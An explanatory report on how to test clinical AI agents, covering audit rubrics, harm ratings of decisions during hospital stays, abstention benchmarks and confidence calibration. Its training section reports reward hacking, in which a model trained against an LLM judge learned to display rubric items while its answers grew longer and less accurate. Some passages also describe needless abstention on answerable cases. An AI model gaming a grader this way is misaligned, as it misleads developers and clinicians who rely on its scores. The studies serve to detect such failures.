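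A reasonable compromise would be for clinicians to mark only the one or two steps that no sound investigation can leave out. A correct verdict would earn credit only if the agent took those steps and avoided every forbidden one. In the encephalopathy scenario, the essential step would be to look for a fluid sample when the patient has ascites. The three undocumented investigations would get no credit, but an agent that looked for the sample in an unexpected part of the record would still earn it.

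Anthropic recommends that the task description make clear everything a grader checks. As with the decision rules, a clinical audit can't follow this completely. It seems fair for the description to leave out steps that any competent clinician would take, such as looking for a fluid sample, but not conventions that exist only in the benchmark.

### Rubrics of different lengths

Missing a 2-point step lowers the process score by 29 percentage points in a scenario with 7 available points, but by only 12.5 percentage points in a scenario with 16. A longer list of forbidden steps also gives an agent more chances to lose its credit. If an agent had a 3% chance of taking each forbidden step, independently of the others, it would take at least one in about 9% of runs with three forbidden steps and 22% of runs with eight.

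A lower score in one scenario therefore doesn't show that an agent investigates those cases less carefully. Comparisons between systems are more reliable, because all sixteen were tested on the same cases with the same rubrics. To compare scenarios, a tester can report how often agents took each step, which also helps developers see what to fix.

The length of the agent's report may also affect its grade. An agent that explains its reasoning in detail gives a judge more statements to mark as forbidden inferences than one that writes a vague report. If required steps earned no points, agents could score well by writing as little as possible.

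### Training an agent to satisfy the rubric

Developers can use rubrics for training as well as testing. A model writes an answer, a judge scores it against a rubric, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. But the model may learn to display the steps in the rubric without doing better work.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested this with medical and science questions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B), and had three frontier models check the judges' decisions. In the medical run with the weak judge, the three models unanimously rejected 39% of the newly credited criteria at the start of training and 65% by the end. With the stronger judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%.

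Weak and strong judges made similar kinds of mistakes. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, credited the model with things it hadn't stated, or gave credit for a related but different point. An LLM judge could make the second mistake in an audit by crediting an agent with considering an abdominal infection when its report only listed some cultures.

Medical training with the stronger judge still had the problem. The three frontier models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they graded with the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they graded overall quality without it. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and overall quality by 1.02. The trained model's answers were much longer and contained more false claims.

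The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and only 8.6% concerned errors or unwanted content. Mahmoud and colleagues caution that they found a correlation and did not change the weights to test the cause. The judges of overall quality were also language models, so clinicians might have rated the answers differently.

CliniCARE-Bench has two protections that these rubrics lacked. It has nearly as many forbidden steps as required ones, and the judge checks claims about the investigation against the trace, so an agent has to run a search to get credit for it. But a trained agent could still learn to search for a fluid sample in every patient with ascites and then ignore the result. To catch this, a tester could copy the record and add a result that shows infection.

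Researchers have proposed ways to make rubrics harder to exploit during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly omits some criteria at each training step, so a model can't rely on a template that satisfies a fixed list. It can also drop similar criteria together, because otherwise those that remain could still reward the same behavior. Random omission leaves a rubric's weaknesses in place. *RubricArmor* (2026) is a method for repairing them before training begins.

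Chatrath and colleagues planned to release CliniCARE-Bench's scenario specifications and judge prompts openly, so developers may train future models on them, deliberately or not. A hospital that writes its own rubric can publish some criteria, keep the rest private, and compare an agent's scores on the two sets. If a new version of the agent improves only on the published criteria, it has probably learned the rubric.

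## Rating the potential harm of each decision during a hospital stay

Clinicians can write a rubric for an audit because the case is over and they know which evidence a reviewer should look for. An agent that advises doctors during a hospital stay has to recommend something each day, often before the important results arrive, and several plans may be reasonable. A fixed list of steps doesn't suit this work well, so a tester can instead rate how badly each recommendation could have hurt the patient.

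In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) replay a patient's case and rate the potential harm of every decision a system makes on the way to its final diagnosis. They call the sequence of decisions a trajectory and their method ClinTraj.

### Replaying a stay one checkpoint at a time

The replay has a checkpoint at admission and on each later day that brought new results. At each checkpoint, the system receives the evidence available by then and its own earlier decisions. It lists possible diagnoses and recommends tests, treatment, and whether the patient should stay or go home. At the last checkpoint it also gives a final diagnosis.

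It can be hard to tell from a record when each fact became known. A language model split the hospital's free-text notes into events, each with an exact quotation and the day when staff could have known it. If the day was unclear, the team used the latest plausible one, so that mistakes would withhold evidence rather than reveal it early. At one hospital, 201 of the 361 non-final checkpoints depended on inferred timing. The team also hid the doctors' assessments and plans, but 79 of that hospital's 96 admission notes still contained a diagnosis from the referring clinic.

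In a separate run, Chen and colleagues gave five models the complete record at every checkpoint and asked what they would have decided at the time. An LLM judge found that 51.2% of the decisions before the final checkpoint explicitly relied on results that didn't exist yet. Clinically unacceptable decisions occurred in 88.7% of trajectories, compared with 55.3% when the team released the evidence gradually. The share of trajectories with an acceptable final diagnosis was almost the same (77.8% and 77.4%), so scoring only the diagnosis would not have revealed the difference.

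### Two ratings for each decision

Raters score each decision for clinical validity and potential harm. The scales run in opposite directions.

| Score | Clinical validity | Potential harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unacceptable | None |
| 1 | Suboptimal but defensible | Mild, such as temporary discomfort |
| 2 | Acceptable | Moderate, such as a delay that lets the patient deteriorate |
| 3 | Not used | Severe, such as a risk of death or permanent disability |

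Raters first split each decision into parts, such as a diagnosis, a test or a plan for discharge. The whole decision gets the lowest validity score and the highest harm score given to any of its parts. Chen and colleagues call a decision potentially unsafe if its harm score is 2 or 3. They keep the scales separate because an unjustified blood test can be unacceptable but nearly harmless, while a defensible operation can carry a real risk.

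Raters can also penalize omissions, but only if the patient needed the missing action at that point or the system explicitly rejected it. Otherwise, a system could lose marks every day for the same missing test.

Here is an invented patient with chest pain. Troponin is a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood, and an ECG records the heart's electrical activity.

| Checkpoint | New evidence | System's advice | Validity | Harm |
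|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admission | Chest tightness on stairs for six months; normal ECG and troponin | Suspect coronary disease, start aspirin and a statin, repeat the troponin | 2 | 0 |
| Day 2 | Normal troponin in the morning; 20 minutes of chest pain at rest in the afternoon | Stable coronary disease, discharge today | **0** | **2** |
| Day 3 | Normal repeat ECG and troponin | Stay in hospital for a coronary angiogram | 1 | 1 |
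| Final | One narrowed coronary artery on the angiogram | Chronic coronary artery disease, medication and follow-up | 2 | 0 |

The final diagnosis was correct, but the advice on day 2 was unsafe. Pain at rest can be a sign of a heart attack, and the system recommended sending the patient home without another ECG or troponin test. The tests were normal, but nobody could have known that when the system gave its advice.

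The system also benefited from the real doctors' decisions. The day 3 results exist only because the doctors kept the patient in the hospital and repeated the tests. If they had followed the system's advice, it might never have received the angiogram.

### Guarding against hindsight

The raters know the patient's documented final diagnosis, which helps them recognize risks that a system missed. But people tend to judge a decision differently once they know how the case ended. In a June 2023 experiment, *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation of Resident Clinical Reasoning?*, 62 supervisors scored decisions by trainee family doctors. Each case had two versions that differed only in the final sentence, which described a good or bad outcome. The average score was 6.26 out of 10 after a good outcome and 5.25 after a bad one.

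Longer records may make hindsight bias worse. *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias in acute unplanned medical care* also found this bias, and suggests that reviewers with more information may search it for signs that confirm a bad outcome.

ClinTraj has four rules to limit this. Raters must judge each decision on the evidence available at its checkpoint, accept reasonable alternatives, and not penalize a system for missing a diagnosis that the evidence didn't yet support. They may give a harm score of 2 or 3 only if they can identify a credible consequence for this patient. The human raters also see the checkpoints in order and can't change a score after submitting it.

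These are sensible precautions, but Chen and colleagues didn't test how well they work. A tester could check this by asking a second group to rate the same decisions without knowing the final diagnosis.

### Unsafe decisions before correct diagnoses

The study's 300 cases included 96 cardiology admissions from a teaching hospital in China and 96 from MIMIC-IV. The other 108 came from a public benchmark, *ASCENT* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which splits written cases from the MedQA examination into stages, such as the patient's history, physical examination and laboratory results.

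An LLM judge, Qwen3.8-27B, rated all 1,289 trajectories. Three annotators from a group of ten with clinical backgrounds then rated each decision in a sample of 300 trajectories. The team used the median of their three scores, and a senior physician decided cases of wide disagreement. The team sampled trajectories that the judge had flagged at a higher rate, then weighted the results to represent all 1,289. The percentages below are based on these human ratings.

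| | Chinese hospital | MIMIC-IV | ASCENT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single models tested | GPT-5.6 Sol, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemma-3-27B, MedGemma-27B, HuatuoGPT-o1-7B | Gemma-3-27B, MedGemma-27B, HuatuoGPT-o1-7B | Gemma-3-27B, MedGemma-27B, HuatuoGPT-o1-7B |
| Average decisions before the final one | 3.8 | 4.8 | 1.7 |
| Trajectories with a potentially unsafe decision | 55.2% | 76.2% | 39.6% |
| 95% confidence interval | 42.9–66.9% | 59.5–87.5% | 25.8–55.3% |
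| Trajectories with an unacceptable decision | 24.8% | 51.0% | 24.3% |
| Potentially unsafe, same three models | 63.6% | 76.2% | 39.6% |

These percentages cover only trajectories that ended in an acceptable diagnosis. At the Chinese hospital, 78.6% of all trajectories ended in one, so about 43 of every 100 trajectories there reached an acceptable diagnosis after a potentially unsafe decision. At least one decision was rated severe for potential harm in 11.3% of the trajectories with an acceptable diagnosis.

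The team also ran a Gemma-based multi-agent system on half of the cases from each source, and one based on GPT-5.6 Sol on half of the hospital cases. Newer versions of GPT have come out since.

The gap between the hospital and MIMIC-IV is 21 percentage points, partly because the models run on MIMIC-IV were weaker. For the three models that ran on both, the gap is 12.6 points. Chen and colleagues kept MIMIC-IV on their own machines because of PhysioNet's data rules, so they did not run the two strongest models on it. They didn't run those models on ASCENT either, although it is public.

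Most of the remaining difference could come from the number of decisions. If a share R of trajectories contains at least one unsafe decision, and each of the n decisions in a trajectory has the same independent chance of being unsafe, that chance is 1 − (1 − R)^(1/n). For the three shared models, this gives about 24% per decision at the hospital and 26% on both MIMIC-IV and ASCENT. The calculation is rough because unsafe decisions probably cluster in difficult cases, but it suggests that ASCENT's lower figure mainly reflects its shorter cases rather than safer advice.

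At the hospital, GPT-5.6 Sol reached an acceptable final diagnosis in 91.6% of its trajectories, the highest rate of any model. However, 35.2% of those successful trajectories contained a potentially unsafe decision. The models also ranked differently on diagnostic accuracy than on safety. Gemma-3-27B reached an acceptable diagnosis more often than DeepSeek V4 Pro, but a larger share of its successful trajectories contained a potentially unsafe decision.

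The most common failure at the hospital was omitting something urgent, which made up 42.0% of the failures that raters recorded. Premature closure, or settling on a diagnosis too early, accounted for another 15.0%. The share of potentially unsafe decisions rose slightly during the stay, from 23.0% at admission to 29.0% at the second-to-last checkpoint.

### Correcting the first error

If a system gives unsafe advice, a doctor might catch it and tell the system to try again. To test this, Chen and colleagues took 150 trajectories, 50 from each source, and found the first decision in each that the judge had flagged as a serious error. They kept everything up to that point the same, then reran the next two checkpoints with different feedback.

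| Feedback | Original error resolved at the next checkpoint | New potentially unsafe problem within two checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 16.0% |
| "Rejected, reconsider" | 24.8% | 19.7% |
| Correction with clinical content | 73.6% | 30.2% |

A bare rejection worked about as well as no feedback. The full correction, which described the problem, gave the right action and explained why, worked just as well when written as ordinary prose (72.6%). Its success is partly to be expected, because a system that receives the right action only has to adopt it.

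New problems, unrelated to the original error, followed full corrections more often than bare rejections, by 10.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 19.1). Chen and colleagues suspect that systems kept following a correction after the evidence had changed. In the chest pain example, a correction on day 2 might tell the system to treat a possible heart attack, and the system might continue that treatment on day 3 despite the normal tests. Claims unsupported by the new evidence made up 21.0% of the new problems after a full correction and 13.0% after a bare rejection, which fits this explanation but leaves most of the problems unexplained.

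Another possibility is that a system changes more of its plan when it accepts a correction, so it has more chances to make a new mistake. A system that mostly repeats its old advice would make fewer new mistakes but leave the original one uncorrected.

The full correction was still clearly better. In 39.6% of cases, it fixed the error and left the system with defensible advice and no new unsafe problem within two checkpoints. A bare rejection achieved this in at most 15.0% of cases, because only that share had defensible and safe advice even at the next checkpoint.

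A language model wrote the corrections, and the annotators considered 72.0% of them clinically valid. They confirmed the original error in only 84 of the 150 cases, although the results for those cases were similar. Doctors' corrections can be wrong too. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) tested whether models repeat harmful next steps that clinicians suggest, and found that these suggestions steer models toward harmful recommendations. A tester should therefore include some wrong corrections and check whether the system follows them.

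### How reliable are the harm ratings?

No patient received any of this advice, so the ratings measure potential harm rather than actual injuries. A doctor might have ignored the plan to discharge the patient with chest pain, or a nurse might have repeated the ECG anyway. The 55.2% figure doesn't mean the systems would have harmed more than half of these patients.

Chen and colleagues also didn't rate the real doctors' decisions on the same scale, so it's hard to know whether 55.2% is worse than ordinary care. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) provides a reference point for single consultations. It tested 24 systems on giving the kind of written advice that specialists send to primary care doctors. The systems' advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, while doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37%.

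More than 80% of the severe errors in that study were omissions, so both studies found that systems often leave out important actions. Some of these omissions may be artifacts of grading. Wu and colleagues warn that their automatic grader often counted an action as missing when the system had only implied it. The same could happen in ClinTraj, where systems had to give their decisions in a compact, structured form.

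The LLM judge was a poor substitute for human raters of harm. It rated 50.0% of decisions potentially unsafe, compared with 23.5% in the human reference standard. Agreement between the two was weak for harm (kappa 0.21) and higher for whether the final diagnosis was acceptable (kappa 0.54). *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) proposes using a jury of language models to rate harm because physician ratings are hard to scale. Before relying on such a jury, a tester should check whether it also overestimates harm.

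The human annotators didn't agree much with each other either. Their Krippendorff's alpha, which uses the same scale as kappa, was 0.23 on the full harm scale. Experts in Wu and colleagues' study agreed on 95.5% of actions they considered appropriate or inappropriate, but they had an easier task. They rated specific actions from a list, and their scores counted as agreeing if they were within two points of each other on a nine-point scale.

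Disagreement between raters matters more for a whole trajectory than for one decision, because a single unsafe rating marks the whole trajectory as unsafe. If raters wrongly flagged 10% of safe decisions, they would flag about 34% of trajectories with four safe decisions. Taking the median of three scores and adding senior review reduce this problem, but some error probably remains. The three senior physicians were co-authors who had helped define the criteria, so an independent panel would be a useful check.

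Nearly two-thirds of the cases came from cardiology, where a delay of a few hours can be dangerous. A hospital that wants to use an agent in dermatology, for example, would need its own cases and harm criteria.

### Scoring how a model gathers information

ClinTraj gives each system the evidence, so it can't show whether the system would have asked for the right information. *ClinEnv* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 3,509 MIMIC-IV admissions divided into decision stages. As in Hager and colleagues' test, the model has to request information before deciding. It can question a simulated patient and nurse, order laboratory tests, and look up earlier admissions.

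For each source, an LLM judge lists the key facts available and counts how many the model obtained. Coverage is the average share across the sources. Efficiency is

coverage / max(1, K / A),

where K is the number of requests and A is the number of sources. A model that obtains 40% of the facts with eight requests to four sources has an efficiency of 0.2. However, the paper's appendix gives a different formula for the released code, coverage × N / (N + K), where N is the number of key facts. With 100 facts, the same model would score 0.37. Anyone who compares efficiency scores should check which formula produced them.

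GPT-5.4 did best of the seven models, though it now has several successors. Its coverage was 0.430, and its decisions matched the recorded care with an F1 of 0.306. It did much better on diagnoses (0.511) than on stages that required a drug or procedure (0.172), even though the software specified how many items of each type to submit.

The correlation between obtaining more facts and making better decisions at a given stage was only 0.08. Lu and colleagues conclude that the models lacked clinical judgment rather than information. That may be true, but coverage counts every key fact in a source, whether or not it matters for the decision. A doctor who asked only the few questions that mattered could get a low coverage score.

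ClinEnv also doesn't measure harm. It rewards a model for matching the real doctors' choices, and Lu and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonable alternative may count as a miss. In one case, GPT-5.4 chose ferrous sulfate for a patient's anemia, while the doctors had used ferrous gluconate, another iron supplement. The scoring gives partial credit for similar drugs, but a model can lose as many points for a harmless difference as for a dangerous one.

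The same case shows a problem with the measure of wasted tests. GPT-5.4 asked for iron studies, a sensible request for a patient with anemia and small red blood cells. The doctors hadn't ordered them, so the software counted the request as waste. The simulated patient and nurse were also unreliable, as both said there was no sign of an endoscopy during the stay when the patient had already had one.

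At each new stage, ClinEnv tells the model what the real doctors decided earlier, so one bad decision doesn't affect the next. ClinTraj instead shows the system its own earlier decisions. This choice can greatly affect scores. On ASCENT, o3-mini, a 2025 model, had an F1 of 0.72 when Choi and colleagues gave it the correct earlier impressions, but 0.10 when it had to use its own. In the second case, it never recovered from any of its 275 wrong impressions. Carried-over mistakes can't explain the whole drop, since the score had already fallen by 0.52 at the first step, before there was an earlier impression to carry over. Choi and colleagues recommend reporting both versions, which would help a tester distinguish a system that makes many separate mistakes from one that can't recover from its first.

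## Testing whether the agent abstains when it should

An audit agent reviews a hospital stay after it has ended, so it can't recommend another test when the evidence is insufficient, as an agent advising doctors during the stay could. If nobody measured a patient's creatinine after a scan, the audit agent should abstain by returning "lack of data" or an equivalent such as "unable to determine".

An agent over-commits when it gives a definite answer although the reference verdict is to abstain, and over-abstains when it abstains although the record settles the question. Chatrath and colleagues measure over-commitment as the share of undecidable cases that get a "yes" or "no", and over-abstention as the share of decidable cases that get one of the two indeterminate verdicts.

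A test of abstention needs both decidable and undecidable cases. If every case were undecidable, an agent that always refused to answer would get a perfect score despite being useless to a hospital. On CliniCARE-Bench, an agent that always returned "lack of data" would never over-commit, but it would over-abstain on every decidable case and get 123 of 750 verdicts right (16.4%).

Testers can easily find decidable cases, but they usually have to build undecidable ones, and how they build them affects what the test measures.

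### Removing facts from examination questions

The simplest method is to take a question with a known answer and delete details needed to reach it. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) did this in *Knowing When to Abstain*, using questions from MedQA and from AMBOSS, a private collection of clinical reasoning questions. Their benchmark, MedAbstain, has four versions of each question: the original, one with an added option to abstain, one with the needed details removed, and one with both changes. GPT-4.1-mini identified which details to remove, and the team removed them.

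The team measured the models' uncertainty with conformal prediction, which turns a model's probabilities into a set of plausible answers. They chose an acceptable error rate of 10% and set aside 30% of the questions with known answers for calibration. They scored each calibration question as 1 minus the probability the model assigned to the correct answer, then found the value that 90% of these scores don't exceed.

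Suppose this value is 0.8. Then the model gave the correct answer a probability of at least 0.2 on 90% of the calibration questions. For each new question, the prediction set contains every option with a probability of at least 0.2. If the model's probabilities are 0.90, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01, the set has one option. If they are 0.45, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.05, it has three, which may be a sign that the model should abstain. Machcha and colleagues also used a second score, which adds up the probabilities of all the options at least as likely as the correct one.

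The method guarantees that the set will contain the correct answer at least 90% of the time, even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate. But the 90% is an average over many questions, and the guarantee holds only if the new questions resemble the calibration questions. A hospital that calibrated an agent on intensive care records couldn't rely on it in a dermatology clinic.

For a clinical audit, a tester could build a prediction set from the four verdicts and send a case to a person whenever the set contains both "yes" and "no". This requires a probability for each verdict, which OpenAI doesn't release for its reasoning models. Machcha and colleagues left those models out of their experiments on reasoning for this reason. A tester could instead run the agent many times and count its verdicts, but this would be expensive.

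Giving models the option to abstain generally made them more uncertain and more likely to abstain, and it had a much larger effect than removing the facts. Larger models and step-by-step reasoning brought little improvement. Machcha and colleagues see the abstention option as a way to make models safer.

That conclusion is only partly justified. Extra abstention on questions that still have all their facts is over-abstention. The prediction sets may also have grown simply because there was one more option to include. Deleting an important fact doesn't always make a question unanswerable, because the remaining facts may still point to one diagnosis.

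### Missing data that may not matter

To avoid that last problem, *ClinDet-Bench* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) uses clinical scores, for which simple arithmetic shows whether a missing item matters. One of its 16 scores is CHADS₂, which estimates stroke risk in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. It gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or over, and two points for an earlier stroke or mini-stroke. A total of 2 or more means high risk.

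The tester works out the lowest and highest totals that the missing items allow. If both fall on the same side of the threshold, the case is determinable. These three invented patients each have one item missing.

| Known facts | Missing item | Possible total | Is the patient at high risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 80, high blood pressure, no heart failure or stroke | Diabetes | 2–3 | Yes |
| Aged 60, no high blood pressure, heart failure or stroke | Diabetes | 0–1 | No |
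| Aged 60, high blood pressure, no heart failure or diabetes | Earlier stroke | 1–3 | Unable to determine |

The same logic lies behind the kidney scenario in CliniCARE-Bench, which requires two creatinine readings for a "no" but only one for a "yes".

A physician wrote 94 short cases, some complete and some with items missing. Watanabe and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, all of which now have successors. Each model was tested only on the scores it could explain correctly, so its errors weren't due to ignorance of the rules. With a plain prompt, the models were right on average in about 98% of complete cases and 88% of incomplete cases where the answer could still be determined, but in only 45% of cases where it couldn't. GPT-5.2 recognized just 11% of the cases where the answer couldn't be determined. Each model was tested on about 20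 to 30 cases of each kind.

When the team asked for step-by-step reasoning, it could see where the models went wrong. In 102 of 125 errors (82%), the model filled in the missing item with a plausible value, typically by assuming that a condition the case didn't mention was absent. In another 18, the model gave up because something was missing, or chose the more severe category as a precaution.

Treating an unmentioned condition as absent is sometimes sensible. Doctors often write down only the conditions a patient has, so a detailed history that lists high blood pressure but not a stroke is some evidence that the patient hasn't had one. Some doctors might have made the same assumption, but Watanabe and colleagues didn't test any because they reasoned that a perfect score was possible in principle. The rules for an audit should specify which sources are complete enough to treat a condition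 they don't mention as absent.

### Changing one condition in the question

In both of these tests, the model receives a short text and can see all of it. An audit agent also has to search the record before it can say that something is missing. *EHR-RobustGym* (Qiao, Jin and colleagues, September 2026) tests this with 5,486 pairs of questions built from MIMIC-IV, 1,008 of which are reserved for testing. The two questions in a pair have the same clinical purpose but differ in one condition, so that the first can be answered from the record and the second cannot. The record itself stays the same, which avoids the contradictions that editing it can introduce.

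In one unanswerable question, the agent must report the first insulin dose that a patient received after their blood potassium first went above 6.0 mmol/L. Doctors use insulin to treat high potassium, so an auditor might reasonably ask this. The record shows 10 units of insulin at 09:00, the first potassium result above 6.0 at 10:00, and no insulin after that. The correct answer is therefore "NULL", the benchmark's word for abstaining. An agent that answers "10 units" has found the right drug for the right patient, but the patient received that dose an hour before the high potassium result.

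The benchmark has three types of unanswerable question. In one, a required record is absent. In another, the record exists but a value is missing or contradicts the question. In the hardest type, all the entries exist but no combination of them meets the conditions.

The agent also has to justify its abstention. An answer of "NULL" counts only if GPT-5.2 judges that the results of the agent's own searches show why the question has no answer. A failed query isn't enough, and neither is an empty result from the wrong admission. This rule would catch undocumented "lack of data" verdicts like those that three systems returned in the hepatic encephalopathy case.

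The table shows results for seven models, several of which have successors. The middle column averages the published results for the three types of question.

| Model | Correct on answerable questions | Abstained on unanswerable questions | Abstained with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.4% | 62.0% | 58.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 82.4% | 37.4% | 37.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.3% | 64.4% | 55.8% |
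| DeepSeek V3.2 | 74.6% | 60.3% | 53.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62.5% | 29.0% | 26.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 37.7% | 80.6% | 28.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 16.7% | 12.0% | 5.6% |
| Average | 62.2% | 49.4% | 37.9% |

GPT-4.1 abstained most often, so it would look like the safest model if abstentions were scored without checking the evidence for them. But evidence supported only about a third of its abstentions, and it got most of the answerable questions wrong. Kimi K2.5 rarely abstained, but evidence supported nearly all of its abstentions.

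The average fell from 62.2% on answerable questions to 37.9% on unanswerable ones. Part of this drop comes from the stricter grading. If every "NULL" had counted as correct, the average on unanswerable questions would have been 49.4%, although GPT-4.1 accounts for much of the difference. For the benchmark's questions about groups of patients, the agent must withhold the answer if fewer than five patients qualify. About a quarter of the unanswerable questions involve groups of one to four, so they test whether the agent follows a reporting rule as well as whether it notices missing evidence. The drop was about as large on questions about a single patient, which are closer to a clinical audit, where the average fell from 76.8% to 49.5%.

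Some of the failures are also less serious than the score implies. In one question, the agent had to give the earliest potassium result from a patient's first hospitalization, which was wrongly described as including a diagnosis of atrial fibrillation. That diagnosis belonged to the second hospitalization. GPT-5.4 identified the error, explained it, and gave the result from the second stay. The grader marked this wrong. An auditor who read only the answer would be misled, but one who read the explanation might find the response more useful than "NULL".

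GPT-5.4 made a worse mistake on a question that wrongly described a patient's second insulin entry as a dose that staff had given. The model skipped that entry and reported the dose from the third one, without flagging the question's error.

Two reviewers checked 344 of the hardest test pairs and found that 92% were valid, and the team corrected the invalid ones before calculating the final scores. Qiao and colleagues report abstention rates only for the unanswerable questions, so it is unclear how many of GPT-5.4's failures on answerable questions (21.7%) were wrong answers and how many were needless abstentions. A tester should report these two kinds of failure separately.

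### Prompting and training

Telling a model to be careful is easy, so it is worth trying first. Watanabe and colleagues compared a plain prompt with one that asked the model to think step by step and a "safe" prompt that added a warning that the user would go to prison if the model made a mistake. The scores are simple averages across the eight models.

| Prompt | Determinable with data missing | Undeterminable |
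|---|---|---|
| Plain | 88% | 45% |
| Step by step | 90% | 56% |
| "Safe" | 86% | 65% |

Watanabe and colleagues found that models and prompts that scored higher on undeterminable cases tended to score lower on determinable ones (rank correlation −0.45). They conclude that reducing premature answers inevitably increases unnecessary abstention.

"Inevitably" is too strong a word for the trade-off between determinable and undeterminable cases. Step-by-step reasoning raised the average score on both, and the "safe" prompt raised the average on undeterminable cases by 20 points while lowering the other by about 3. Gemini 3 Pro went from 43% to 67% on undeterminable cases and got every determinable one right with all three prompts. Llama 4 Maverick showed a clearer trade-off, gaining 22 points on one kind of case and losing 19 on the other. Asking the models to check their own answers didn't help.

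Prompting had a smaller effect in EHR-RobustGym, which added one sentence telling the agent to check that the record contained supporting evidence. Across the seven models in the table above, success on unanswerable questions changed by −0.5 to +6.1 points. The two results don't conflict, because this instruction was much milder than the "safe" prompt and the agents had to find the evidence themselves.

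More specific instructions may work better. After Chatrath and colleagues revised the guidance on ambiguity in CliniCARE-Bench's prompts during development, the systems recognized roughly three times as many medically ambiguous cases, with no change in overall accuracy. The researchers don't give exact figures because they later revised the labels too.

Training has produced much larger gains, at least for small models. Qiao and colleagues first trained five models on successful examples from stronger models, then rewarded them for each correct answer or justified abstention on new questions. Qwen3-14B had the best result.

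| Qwen3-14B | Answerable | Unanswerable |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 12.1% | 5.9% |
| With the extra sentence in the prompt | 8.1% | 3.7% |
| After training on examples | 42.4% | 34.7% |
| After practice with rewards (PPO) | 70.4% | 62.6% |

After training, this small model did better on unanswerable questions than Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, which had no such training. It did equally well on types of question that were not in its training data. But most of the improvement probably came from learning to use the database at all, since the model could answer few questions of either kind beforehand. The practice stage raised both scores by 28 points, which is consistent with a general gain in skill. The training also used the same grader as the test, so the model may have learned what that grader accepts.

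Another experiment with a similar model, Qwen3-8B, shows why training also needs both kinds of question. The team trained three copies on 1,000 examples each.

| Training examples | Answerable | Unanswerable |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable only | 35.4% | 1.1% |
| Unanswerable only | 0.0% | 51.8% |
| Half of each | 30.1% | 29.4% |

A developer who tested only on unanswerable questions would have picked the second copy, which never answered anything correctly.

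### Abstention in clinical audits

In the August 2026 evaluation of CliniCARE-Bench, the sixteen systems over-committed on 21.3% to 55.3% of the about 150 undecidable cases and over-abstained on 7.3% to 16.5% of the about 600 decidable cases. The table shows eight of the systems, and several of their developers have since released newer models.

| Model | Over-commitment (cases) | Over-abstention (cases) | Calibration error |
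|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.3% (32) | 11.2% (67) | 0.256 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30.7% (46) | 10.8% (65) | 0.046 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 32.0% (48) | 10.5% (63) | 0.064 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 38.0% (57) | 7.3% (44) | 0.251 |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.7% (58) | 7.7% (46) | 0.090 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 39.3% (59) | 16.5% (99) | 0.229 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 42.0% (63) | 7.5% (45) | 0.262 |
| MiniMax M3 | 55.3% (83) | 10.5% (63) | 0.191 |

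Every system's over-commitment rate was higher than its over-abstention rate, and Chatrath and colleagues conclude that every system abstains too little. But some systems abstained too often overall. Opus 5 abstained in 165 cases, more than the 150 in which it should have, and it often abstained in the wrong ones. The same is true of six other systems, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna. Making these systems more cautious across the board would increase the number of abstentions, which is already too high.

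Precision on the two indeterminate verdicts shows the same problem. Depending on the system, "lack of data" verdicts matched the reference 46% to 67% of the time, and "medically ambiguous" verdicts matched it 26% to 65% of the time. Kimi K2.7 Code had the lowest precision on "medically ambiguous", with 14 correct out of about 53. Low precision on this verdict is hard to avoid because only 27 of the 750 cases are medically ambiguous. A system that wrongly gave the verdict in 4% of the other cases would produce about 29 false positives, more than the 27 cases it could correctly identify.

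Poor searching may contribute to Gemini 3.1 Pro's low over-commitment rate, but it probably isn't the whole explanation. The model searched the fewest required sources, and an agent that finds less has more reason to report a lack of data. However, an agent that abstained only because it searched badly should also over-abstain often, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's over-abstention rate was close to average.

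### Does the agent's confidence mean anything?

Each report in CliniCARE-Bench includes a stated confidence, which is the agent's estimate of the chance that its verdict is right. If these numbers were reliable, a hospital could accept confident verdicts and send the rest to a person. An agent is well calibrated if the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time, and likewise at other confidence levels.

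Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far an agent is from this. The tester sorts the reports into groups by stated confidence (Chatrath and colleagues use ten equal ranges) and calculates

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |confidence_b − accuracy_b|,

where n_b is the number of reports in group b, n is the total, and the last two terms are the group's average confidence and its accuracy.

Suppose an agent writes 100 reports. It states 95% confidence in 60 of them and is right in 48 (80%), and it states 75% confidence in the other 40 and is right in 28 (70%). Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 0.11.

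The sixteen systems' ECE ranged from 0.046 for Sonnet 5 to 0.262 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The three Gemini systems had the highest ECE, although their accuracy was in the middle of the field. They used only a few distinct confidence values, and in a subset of 148 cases one of them used just three. Gemini 3.5 Flash was 71.9% accurate. A system with that accuracy would get about the same ECE by stating 98% confidence every time, and a confidence value that never changes can't help a reviewer choose which reports to check.

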